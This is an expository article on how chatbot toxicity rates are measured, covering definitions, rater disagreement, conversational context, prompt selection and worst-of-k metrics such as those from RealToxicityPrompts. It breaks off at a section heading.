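# Measuring the Toxicity of Chatbot Replies When Raters Disagree

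## What a toxicity figure for a chatbot consists of

A toxicity figure for a chatbot measures how often its replies are insulting, hateful or otherwise abusive. It is usually a percentage, such as 10% of replies. Companies use these figures to choose a model or to compare a new version with the old one, and researchers use them to rank systems. The figure also depends on choices made in the evaluation, including what to ask the chatbot, who judges its answers and what to do when the judges disagree, so the same chatbot can get different figures.

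A chatbot, or dialogue system, is software that answers a person's messages in conversation. A reply is one message from the chatbot, usually one or a few sentences long. Many toxicity tests instead have a language model continue a fragment of text, and testers treat the continuation much as they would a reply.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote on Twitter like a 19-year-old American. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, then apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) counts Tay among the first and best-known cases of a chatbot producing harmful content.

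Many of Tay's offensive tweets repeated what users had told it to say. Others were its own replies, such as when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

The Tay episode made the problem public, but a toxicity rate could not be calculated from the screenshots in the press. They showed the worst of 96,000 messages, and people had deliberately provoked those. To find out how often Tay was offensive, someone would have had to draw a sample from all its tweets, decide whether a slur repeated on request counts against the chatbot, and have people judge the sample.

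### From a prompt to a percentage

Suppose a person complains to system A that the neighbours' children kept the whole street awake, and system A answers, "Some people have no business raising children." The testers show the complaint and the reply to five people, called raters. The reply and any context shown with it make up one item. Three of the five raters call the reply toxic, so the item's toxic share is 0.6.

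Testers usually want one label per item, and they often get it by majority vote. Three beats two, and the reply goes down as toxic. That label then serves as the ground truth, the single answer that everyone afterwards treats as correct. The toxicity rate is the number of replies with the label "toxic" divided by the number of replies in the test. The whole chain, for an invented test, looks like this:

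| Step | What the testers settle | Invented test of system A |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as toxic | Remarks that insult or demean a person or group |
| Prompts | Which messages the chatbot receives | 200 everyday complaints |
| Replies | How many per prompt, from which version | One per prompt, so 200 items |
| Ratings or scores | Who or what judges each reply | Five raters, who answer "toxic" or "not toxic" |
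| Label | How five ratings become one | "Toxic" if at least three raters say so |
| Rate | What to count and divide by | 20 of 200, or 10% |
| Comparison | Which other system takes the same test | System B: 14 of 200, or 7% |

Changing the label rule can alter a chatbot's toxicity rate considerably, even if the chatbot itself stays the same. If eight of system A's 20 toxic replies were three-to-two splits like the one about the neighbours, requiring four votes out of five would cut its rate from 10% to 6%. System A would then look better than system B does under the old rule.

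Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would separate the first row of the table from the rest. They borrow a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as ideology or media bias. Its first stage narrows a broad idea to an explicit definition with observable signs. For text that demeans social groups, one might choose the groups and then list patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Only afterwards does anyone build the instruments, which include instructions for raters, scoring software and rules for combining ratings. One reason for this order is practical. A policymaker or a member of a targeted group can argue with a written definition, but has a much harder time arguing with a piece of software. (Toxicity has several competing definitions, and they do not pick out the same replies.)

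The prompts matter at least as much. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested was highly likely to produce toxic output when given toxic prompts, while harmless prompts mostly drew harmless output. So a chatbot that gives toxic replies to 10% of hostile prompts is very different from one that gives them to 10% of small talk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that the error rates on its main set of test conversations do not represent ordinary use, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well.

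*CausalDetox* (2026), a paper on making language models less toxic, reprints its raters' instructions. Each rater judged 60 outputs for toxicity and fluency. The instructions list what toxic content includes, such as slurs, threats and language that demeans people for their identity. The outputs came in random order and without model names, which keeps a model's reputation from influencing the ratings. Raters who hesitated between two ratings had to go with their first impression. That is a reasonable way to keep the rating quick, but raters are also likely to disagree about the replies that make them hesitate.

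Raters may also need to see the conversation that led to a reply, because a reply that agrees with a hateful remark can look innocent on its own. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) showed people whole conversations with a chatbot, up to five turns long, and had them assess the last turn.

Software can replace the raters. Dinan and colleagues tested five chatbots on 180 messages in each of four settings: polite small talk, posts from Twitter, abusive remarks, and conversations in which people had tried to goad a bot into saying something unsafe. They checked every reply with three tools. The first was a list of offensive words, and the second was a classifier, a program that had learned from examples to recognise unsafe dialogue. The third, Perspective API, is an online service that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and they counted a reply as toxic if it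 scored at or above a threshold of 0.5. They reported the percentage of replies that each tool flagged and chose not to combine the results into one score, partly to discourage developers from optimising for it.

### Figures that resemble a toxicity rate

Some published toxicity figures measure how toxic a chatbot's worst outputs are, rather than how often its outputs are toxic. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the percentage of all responses that were toxic, the highest score that any output received, and the average score of the 50 most toxic outputs. Only the percentage is a toxicity rate in the sense used here. A chatbot can do well on either kind of measure and badly on the other.

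Readers can mistake an average score for a rate. The toxicity evaluation in one tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, returns the average of a classifier's scores. If nine replies score 0.02 and a tenth scores 0.90, the average is about 0.11. Ten replies that each score 0.11 have practically the same average, but with a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity rate is 10% for the first batch and zero for the second. A measure's name may not show whether it is an average or a rate. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* has a measure called "Toxicity Probability", which it describes as an average score in percentage form.

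A toxicity figure also depends on the number of continuations per prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealToxicityPrompts* presents results for 42 models on 2,006 items from a widely used set of sentence openings, with five continuations for each opening. The set's original measures use 25 continuations, and the lab warns that its results are not directly comparable with the original ones. If each continuation independently has a 10% chance of being toxic, and a test counts a prompt as failed when any continuation is toxic, a model fails on 41% of prompts with five continuations and 93% with 25.

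### What people use the figures for

The most obvious use of a toxicity figure is to choose a model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Evaluations*, a service for customers comparing models before building on one, includes ready-made measures of toxicity, accuracy and robustness.

Developers also check each new version against the last. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card (a short public report on a model), reports that the new model did 1.17 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated test of text safety. The test covers the company's content policies, which are broader than toxicity, but a toxicity score can be compared across versions in the same way. Google DeepMind still describes the two models as similar in safety, because it expects such scores to vary and because staff who read the flagged replies found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or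 not egregious. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported that the text score had improved by 0.4 points and the score across several languages had worsened by 5.4, which the company calls a slight regression.

Both descriptions may be fair, but a reader of the cards has no good way to tell, because the cards give differences without the underlying rates or a margin of error. A rise of 5.4 points from 2% would more than triple the number of bad replies, while the same rise from 50% would increase it by about 11%.

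Rankings are the most public use of toxicity figures. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) ran models through one standard set of tests, including tests for harassment and discrimination, so that readers would not have to compare numbers that each developer had produced in its own way. One of Microsoft's safety leaderboards uses ToxiGen, a collection of sentences about minority groups, to score how well models recognise toxic text. The test does not measure how often a model writes toxic text, though a customer could easily take a high rank as a sign that it seldom does.

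### Where the uncertainty comes from

System A's 10% toxicity figure depends on which replies were rated, who rated them and which instrument they used. Each of the three adds its own uncertainty.

The replies are a sample of everything the chatbot might have said. AWS cut each of its built-in test sets, including RealToxicityPrompts, to 100 randomly chosen prompts, according to its *Use built-in prompt datasets for automatic model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock*. If a chatbot would give toxic replies to 10% of the full set, a random 100 prompts will usually put its rate somewhere between 4% and 16%. System B's 7% rate falls within that range. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Using more prompts and repeating the runs reduces the uncertainty in the measured rate.

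Additional prompts do much less to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters. Aroyo and colleagues note that most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation. If 60% of all potential raters would call the earlier reply about the neighbours toxic, a majority of a random panel of five would call it toxic about 68% of the time. Nearly one panel in three would give it the opposite label. A panel can also be stricter or more lenient than the people who will use the chatbot, and that difference will affect its ratings on every additional prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, makes the general point that adding items does not help when the problem is rater disagreement.

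The instrument is whatever turns a reply into a score or rating. It may be a word list, a classifier with its threshold, or the instructions that human raters follow. If the instrument is an outside service, its owner can change it, and later researchers may not be able to reproduce the scores. *TriEval* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid Perspective API and instead uses a model judge, which is a language model instructed to rate the replies. This removes the dependence on that service, but model judges also change between versions. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across its system cards because its policies, graders and test sets change over time.

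### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not valid.

For a set of chatbots, the lab defines reliability as a share of variance, the usual statistical measure of how widely scores spread:

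reliability = variance due to real differences between the systems ÷ total variance of the scores

Reliability is 0.75 if three quarters of the variance in the scores comes from the chatbots themselves and the remaining quarter from which prompts and raters the testers happened to draw. Reliability is therefore low when nearly every chatbot passes nearly every prompt, because few real differences remain to measure and chance mostly determines the ranking. OpenAI moved to harder conversations because its earlier tests had reached roughly that state.

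Validity is harder to establish than reliability. A list of offensive words is perfectly reliable, since it gives the same result on the same text every time, but it would always pass "Some people have no business raising children" because no single word in the sentence is offensive. Dinan and colleagues faced a similar problem when some of their chatbots appeared safer in conversations where people goaded them than in plainly abusive ones. This may be because the goading was subtler and the chatbots did not understand it, or because the tools missed offensive replies, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

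Testers can't check an instrument against the right answers because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, an abstract concept has no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. They need several kinds of evidence that the instrument is valid, such as a check on whether its definition leaves out common slurs. They also need new evidence whenever they use an old instrument for a new purpose.

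Disagreement among raters does not fit neatly under either of the two ideas. Stanford AIMS Lab treats it as a source of inconsistency that a good test keeps under control. Aroyo and colleagues object to using a single ground truth, because people from different backgrounds hold different views of what is safe, and they argue that a dataset should preserve those differences. Both positions have merit. A rater who clicks through without reading adds only noise, and Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters from one dataset for poor work. But if two careful readers out of five see nothing toxic in the remark about the neighbours, a test that returns "toxic" every time has become reliable by discarding the fact that careful readers disagree about the reply.

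## Defining a toxic reply

Five raters who split three to two on whether "Some people have no business raising children" is toxic may be answering different questions. One rater may count anything unkind as toxic, while another looks only for slurs or attacks on minorities. Testers can prevent some of this disagreement if, before anyone rates a reply, they choose which concept to measure, decide how much of the conversation raters will see, and tell raters whether to give their own opinion or apply a rule.

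### Toxicity and related terms

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw wrote the definition for publishers and moderators of public comments, and researchers later applied it to chatbots.

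Toxicity covers rudeness to anyone, whereas hate speech usually means speech that targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The remark about the neighbours is rude, but it would not normally be hate speech because parents of noisy children are not a protected group. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) instead defines hate as an attack on an individual or group with the intention to vilify, humiliate or incite hatred, and one of its examples is a jibe at a short man. This definition is hard to apply to chatbots because raters would have to decide what a piece of software intended.

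Researchers disagree about whether "offensive" is a broader or narrower term than "toxic", so a measure's name is a poor guide to what it counts. Dinan and colleagues use "offensive" as the umbrella term, covering toxicity, hate speech and abusive language. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, use "toxic" as the umbrella term and include offensive language under it. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, compared definitions from 23 papers and found that they overlapped heavily.

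Profanity is simpler to define because it depends on which words appear, not on their effect. Perspective API gives separate scores for profanity, insults, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. Jigsaw defines each in one sentence but does not explain how they relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete.

"Unsafe" has a different meaning from "toxic". Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, ran a competition for software that detects unsafe replies. They counted a reply as unsafe if it involved any of seven hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. Courteous instructions for making a nerve agent would be unsafe but not toxic. The remark about the neighbours fits none of the seven hazards, although many people would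 call it toxic.

Some researchers call this wider set of harms toxicity too. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort "toxic" text into 15 categories based on OpenAI's usage policy, including illegal activity and fraud, so a reply can count as toxic without containing a rude word.

### "And" or "or"

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the scheme for Jigsaw's raters joined these two conditions with "or", so a rater could label a comment toxic if it met only one of them.

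Jigsaw's own material is inconsistent. A web page from Conversation AI, the research initiative that created Perspective's models, describes the toxicity score as similarity to comments that people have called toxic "or" likely to make them leave. In a set of Conversation AI slides, the question requires both conditions. Different rating projects may have used different wordings.

Whether a definition joins its criteria with "and" or "or" can change the toxicity rate a great deal. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 200 replies are rude, 30 would probably make the user leave, and 12 meet both criteria. With "and", the toxicity rate is 6%. With "or", 38 replies count and the rate is 19%. The extra replies include some that are civil but unwelcome, such as a polite refusal to write a student's essay.

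The second condition also assumes that toxic text drives readers away, and there is evidence against this. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the amount they read. They also cite observational findings that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to attract more replies than others.

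The experiment is the best of this evidence, because the observational findings could appear even if toxicity had no effect, since some topics may attract both anger and attention. But total reading time on a website can rise even as people leave a discussion, because someone who has just been insulted may leave the thread while a hundred onlookers stay to watch. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same text can repel some readers and engage others. Raters therefore need to know which readers are meant before they can say whether a comment will make people leave.

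A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so raters know which person might leave the conversation. They still have to guess why, because people close a chat when the chatbot insults them, when it is useless, or when they have their answer.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on 31 December 2026, but the API's definition of toxicity will remain in use. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects the same definition.

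### How much of the conversation to show

Testers can show raters a single sentence, a reply with the message that prompted it, or a whole conversation. This choice limits which harms a test can detect. Dinan and colleagues describe three kinds of harm, which they call the instigator, yea-sayer and impostor effects.

An instigator produces harmful content itself, as Tay did. A yea-sayer goes along with harmful content from the user. When a user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's chatbot Zo answered, "Heck women :(". An impostor gives a false impression of what it is or can do, such as by passing as human or giving medical advice. In one study, a person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person took this to mean that drinking was fine until then.

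Scoring a sentence alone can identify an instigator if the abuse is in the words. Even then, the audience can matter. One chatbot read out a news story that declared Santa Claus dead, which is a problem only if a child is listening. A yea-sayer is much harder to identify, because "Yes, I agree" looks harmless until raters know what the user said. Siri's message about the alarm also looks harmless alone. It would not be toxic under Jigsaw's definition even if raters saw the whole exchange, so a toxicity rate is the wrong measure for bad medical advice.

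Dinan and colleagues tested for yea-saying, or agreeing with hateful statements, by sending five chatbots 510 such statements about social groups. They compared four automatic methods of detecting agreement with human labels for 75 of the exchanges. Two methods used only the reply, one checking for positive sentiment and the other for the absence of words such as "not". Their correlations with the human labels were 0.22 and −0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match, and neither was clearly different from zero. A safety classifier that also used the user's message reached 0.61, and a classifier trained to recognise agreement reached 0.30. A reply can contain a negation and still agree with the user. More than half of the chatbot DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the hateful statement.

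Human raters also judge differently when they see context, although researchers have mostly tested this on human-written comments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave the same Wikipedia discussion comments to two groups, only one of which saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) compares ratings of tweets with and without the thread above them. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), new raters saw the previous comment when judging comments that earlier raters had judged alone. Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison on Reddit. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) also uses Reddit, but the context is the title and image of the post that started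 the discussion.

| Study | Items | Context | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and discussion title | Toxic comments rose from 4.4% to 6.4% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive tweets fell from 18% to 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 online comments | Previous comment | Toxic share fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6% |
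| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments | Previous comment | Hateful comments rose from about 25% to 28% |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | 1,500 Reddit comments | Title and image of the original post | A higher proportion was toxic |

The effects do not all go in the same direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse in conversations, contrasts the Wikipedia result with the Twitter one. The results probably differ because many of the tweets contained swearing that turned out to be friendly, while few of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic alone. On Twitter, for example, one user complained about an unanswered email in a mock phone script full of swear words, and another replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." In the Wikipedia comments, there was more hidden rudeness for context to reveal than open rudeness for it to excuse. For example, "Great argument!" reads as praise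 until one sees that the previous comment called someone "inherently stupid".

This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the comments in the study by Xenos and colleagues also looked harmless alone, and context still lowered the toxic share more often than it raised it. They describe their result as consistent with the Wikipedia study, but the rate went up in that study. Their comparison is also less controlled, because each comment had ten raters the first time and five from another project the second time, so some of the change may come from the raters. If each comment gets a single label instead of a toxic share, 94.7% of the labels stay the same.

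The overall rate can also hide changes that cancel out. In the Wikipedia study, nine comments became toxic with context and four stopped being toxic, so 13 labels changed but the number of toxic comments rose by only five. The Reddit figures from Yu and colleagues imply that about 38% of labels changed, although the share of hateful comments rose by only three percentage points. Their raters could choose "counter-hate" for comments that challenge hate. Of the comments rated counter-hate with context, 55% had been rated neutral without it and 19% had been rated hateful. The paper's text describes these shifts the other way round, but the rows of its table support this reading. Different people rated the comments with and without context, so some labels would have changed even if context had no effect.

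Menini and colleagues found that tweets in longer threads were less likely to be rated abusive when raters saw the context. The rate was 12% with one earlier tweet, 10% with two to five, and 6% with more. They attribute this to the extra context, but tweets in longer threads were also rated abusive less often when shown alone, at 20%, 18% and 14%. The relative reduction from seeing the context still grows with thread length, from 42% to 56%, so longer context may have had some effect of its own.

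Showing raters more context has drawbacks. In early trials by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, raters tended to ignore the extra discussion, so the researchers showed only the previous comment and made raters say whether it was more, less or equally toxic. Yu and colleagues also showed only one earlier comment, partly because a full conversation can influence which side a rater takes.

The case for showing raters at least the prompt is stronger for chatbot replies than studies of ordinary comments suggest. Xenos and colleagues found that comments whose toxicity depends heavily on the previous message are rare in random samples. But a toxicity test may contain hundreds of hateful prompts, and testers need to catch a short "yes" to any of them.

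Testers who label whole conversations also have to count toxic conversations instead of toxic replies. The share of toxic conversations is not comparable with a toxicity rate per reply, because a conversation with ten replies has ten chances to contain a toxic one. Sampling several continuations per prompt has the same effect.

### The rater's own view or a fixed rule

A rater who knows the definition and has read the conversation still needs to know whose standard to use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask for the rater's own view, as in an opinion survey, while prescriptive instructions ask the rater to apply a written rule even if they disagree with it.

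Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 tweets with 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful. The second group received detailed guidelines and answered whether the tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second, but received only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

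| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. This casts doubt on the assumption that raters given a single sentence like Jigsaw's all apply the same standard. It is only one experiment on hate speech, but the gap between 0.15 and 0.78 is very large.

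High agreement makes the ratings reliable, but the guidelines may still be bad. Detailed guidelines let testers act on disagreement, because it means that either a rater made a mistake or the guidelines need work. They suit a company that wants to know how often its chatbot breaks the company's content policy. But they take a lot of work to write and learn, and raters still have to fill gaps with their own judgement. If the people who write the guidelines exclude the groups targeted by abuse, the guidelines may also ignore what those groups find abusive.

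Descriptive ratings are better for finding out how users would react to a chatbot, or which replies divide them. But Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion accurately takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, far more than the usual three to five. It is also hard to tell whether an unusual rating is a sincere opinion or a mistake. Reducing the ratings to a majority label would discard the minority opinions they are meant to capture.

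Either approach can work if testers choose it deliberately. Madhyastha and colleagues wanted to capture how perceptions differ. After five rounds of trials, they settled on a broad definition centered on content that can hurt a person physically or emotionally, because crowd workers found it easier to use. That definition suits a survey of opinion but is a poor choice for enforcing a policy. Testers go wrong when they collect personal opinions and report them as violations of a standard. The instructions in *CausalDetox* come close to mixing the two, since they list what counts as toxic and then tell hesitant raters to follow their first impression.

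The pronoun in Jigsaw's definition changes what a rater is judging. In Conversation AI's slides, the question is whether a comment would make "you" leave, so raters would report their own reaction. Perspective API's web page uses "someone" instead, which would have them predict how other people would react. A rater who has seen thousands of insults might stay in almost any discussion and still expect most people to leave.

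### Four difficult replies

These choices can change whether a reply counts as toxic, as four examples show. In the first, a user makes a hateful remark about immigrants and the chatbot answers, "Yes, I agree." In the second, the chatbot quotes a slur to explain its history to a student. In the third, it tells a user whose father has died, "Oh shit, I'm so sorry." In the fourth, it answers a request with "No. I won't help with that." The table gives the most natural verdict on each reply under each definition, for a rater who can see the user's message.

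| Does it count as... | Agreement with hate | Quoted slur | Sympathetic swearing | Cold refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | No | Yes, if the list includes slurs | Yes | No |
| Hate speech | Yes, if endorsing an attack counts | No | No | No |
| Toxic, with "and" | Unclear, as the user may be pleased | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on the request |
| Toxic, with "or" | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |
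| Unsafe | Yes, as hate | No | No | No |

Without the user's message, "Yes, I agree" would not be toxic under any definition. Even with the message, it might not count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition if "and" means that a reply must be both disrespectful and likely to make someone leave. The reply is disrespectful to immigrants, but it gives the user who made the remark no reason to leave. A rule for chatbots should therefore state that endorsing abuse counts as toxic. It should also cover evasive answers. When Dinan and colleagues labelled replies by hand, they agreed that "I'm not sure what you mean by that" does not endorse a hateful statement, but they doubted that it was an appropriate response to one.

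A reply can quote a slur without using it hatefully. Yu and colleagues found that only 45% of comments containing a word from lists of hateful terms were hateful in context, and 19% opposed hate. Software often misses this distinction. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that Perspective API was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. A written rule can exempt quotation, so that a chatbot used in teaching isn't unfairly rated as toxic. But some people whom the slur targets may find it painful even in a history lesson, and only a test that collects their own views would detect this.

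Sympathetic swearing is easier to classify, because context usually makes the tone clear. Menini and colleagues measured the association between profanity and the label "abusive" on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.77 when raters saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread. Raters who lack context seem to rely on swear words instead. A tester who shows raters only the reply will penalise a chatbot for sympathetic swearing and may miss cruel replies that contain no profanity.

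The cold refusal is reasonable if the user wanted help with stalking someone, and probably rude if the user wanted help with a cover letter. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give a similar example, "nope, I don't think so", which seems harmless until the reader learns that it answered the question "might it be that I am sincere?" If the definition uses "or", a refusal can count as toxic simply because it is likely to end the conversation. A cautious chatbot that turns down many hostile requests could then get a higher toxicity rate than one that helps with them pleasantly. Testers who care about coldness can measure it separately, as *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) does with its labels for dismissive and condescending comments.

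## Collecting replies and scoring them with software

After defining toxicity, testers collect replies to score, often far more than people could read. Most large tests therefore use software to score them. The resulting toxicity rate depends heavily on which prompts the testers send and which program scores the replies.

### Ordinary, toxic and adversarial prompts

Ordinary prompts resemble the messages that real users send. The best source is a log of real conversations, but usually only the company that runs the chatbot has one, so researchers often use posts from online forums instead. Toxic prompts contain abuse and test whether the chatbot joins in. Adversarial prompts are messages that someone wrote or selected because they make chatbots fail, and they can be polite.

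A chatbot's overall rate of toxic replies depends on the mix of prompts it received. If it gives toxic replies to 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of toxic ones, its rate is about 2% on a set with one toxic prompt in 20, and 10.5% on a set that is half toxic. People often collect adversarial prompts by trying to break a particular model, and that model will then look worse than an equally flawed model whose weaknesses nobody has looked for.

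In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran five older language models through four established prompt sets. Llama 2 carried out only 3.5% of the harmful requests in a set called HarmBench, the lowest share of the five. But on the toxic sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, it tied for the highest toxicity rate, 5.9%, with Mistral 7B, which had carried out 89% of HarmBench's requests. The results differ partly because of the prompts and partly because each set comes with its own scoring software. HarmBench's classifier checks whether the model complied with a harmful request, while RealToxicityPrompts uses Perspective API to score toxicity, so polite instructions for a crime would count as harmful on HarmBench but not as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

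The task also affects the rate, even when the prompts are the same. When Gugg and colleagues told the models to summarise each prompt, Mistral's rate on hateful sentences from ToxiGen rose from 1.4% to 34.3%. They find such shifts alarming because chatbots often summarise text. But their instructions also told the models to capture the intent of the input without adding or omitting anything. An accurate summary of a hateful sentence will contain hateful content, so at least part of the increase probably comes from models following the instructions.

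### Keeping track of the query

A toxic reply to an insult is less surprising than a toxic reply to a harmless question. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) separated the two by scoring the user's message, or query, as well as the reply. They sampled posts at random from four Reddit communities and from /pol/, a notoriously abusive politics board on the forum 4chan. They sent each post as a query to two freely available chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. Perspective API then scored each query and reply, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

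Every pair falls into one of four classes. The most important is a non-toxic query with a toxic reply, because the user did nothing obvious to provoke it. The table shows each class as a percentage of all pairs for three of the five sources, and the last column adds up the two classes with toxic replies.

| Queries from | Chatbot | Both toxic | Only query toxic | Only reply toxic | Neither toxic | Toxicity rate |
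|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan /pol/ | BlenderBot | 3.17 | 24.98 | 5.21 | 66.64 | 8.38 |
| 4chan /pol/ | TwitterBot | 4.30 | 23.87 | 2.68 | 69.15 | 6.98 |
| Reddit politics | BlenderBot | 1.04 | 14.91 | 0.97 | 83.08 | 2.01 |
| Reddit politics | TwitterBot | 2.09 | 13.86 | 1.46 | 82.59 | 3.55 |
| Reddit movies | BlenderBot | 0.51 | 12.38 | 0.45 | 86.66 | 0.96 |
| Reddit movies | TwitterBot | 1.04 | 11.85 | 0.84 | 86.27 | 1.88 |

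Both chatbots are tiny by current standards, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. But they show that changing the prompts can reverse a ranking. BlenderBot had the higher toxicity rate on prompts from /pol/, while TwitterBot had the higher rate on prompts from all four Reddit communities.

The paper's text describes the 5.21% as a share of toxic replies, but each row adds up to 100%, so it must be a share of all pairs. Of BlenderBot's toxic replies on /pol/, 62% followed a non-toxic query, because non-toxic queries were more common. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 11.3% of the toxic queries from /pol/ and 7.3% of the non-toxic ones. For TwitterBot the figures were 15.3% and 3.7%.

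These separate rates are more useful than the total because a tester can apply them to other mixtures of queries. If the rates stayed the same, TwitterBot's total would exceed BlenderBot's if more than about 47% of the queries were toxic.

Perspective API did all of the sorting, so its mistakes affect the classes. The most common words in the non-toxic /pol/ queries that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot were mostly about race, gender and politics. Some of those queries may have been hostile in ways that the software missed. The class "only query toxic" would include every "Yes, I agree" in answer to a hateful post, so a reply in that class is not always a success for the chatbot.

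### Measures based on the worst continuation

A language model can give a harmless answer once and a toxic one the next time, so some tests sample several outputs for each prompt. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known of these tests, RealToxicityPrompts. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, which gave them far more toxic text than a random sample would. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as a prompt, and had each model write 25 short continuations. They then calculated two measures:

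expected maximum toxicity = the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among a prompt's k continuations

toxicity probability = the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among k

Here k is the number of continuations per prompt, and a continuation counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5. An invented test with three prompts and four continuations per prompt shows how the measures work.

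| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.12, 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.55, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.62, 0.45 and 0.80, or about 0.62. The toxicity probability is two prompts out of three, or 67%. Four of the 12 continuations are toxic, so the toxicity rate is 33%. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, also reports the average of all the scores, which here would be 0.32. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could form a very different impression of the same 12 texts depending on which one it is.

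With 25 continuations the gap is larger. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, had a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts, but far fewer than half of its continuations may have been toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.7% would produce that result. The real rate could be higher, because some prompts are much riskier than others.

The highest score also tends to rise with the number of outputs. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. These measures suit a developer who worries about the worst output a chatbot might produce in many attempts. Someone who wants to know how often users will see toxic replies needs the ordinary toxicity rate.

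### What a Perspective score means

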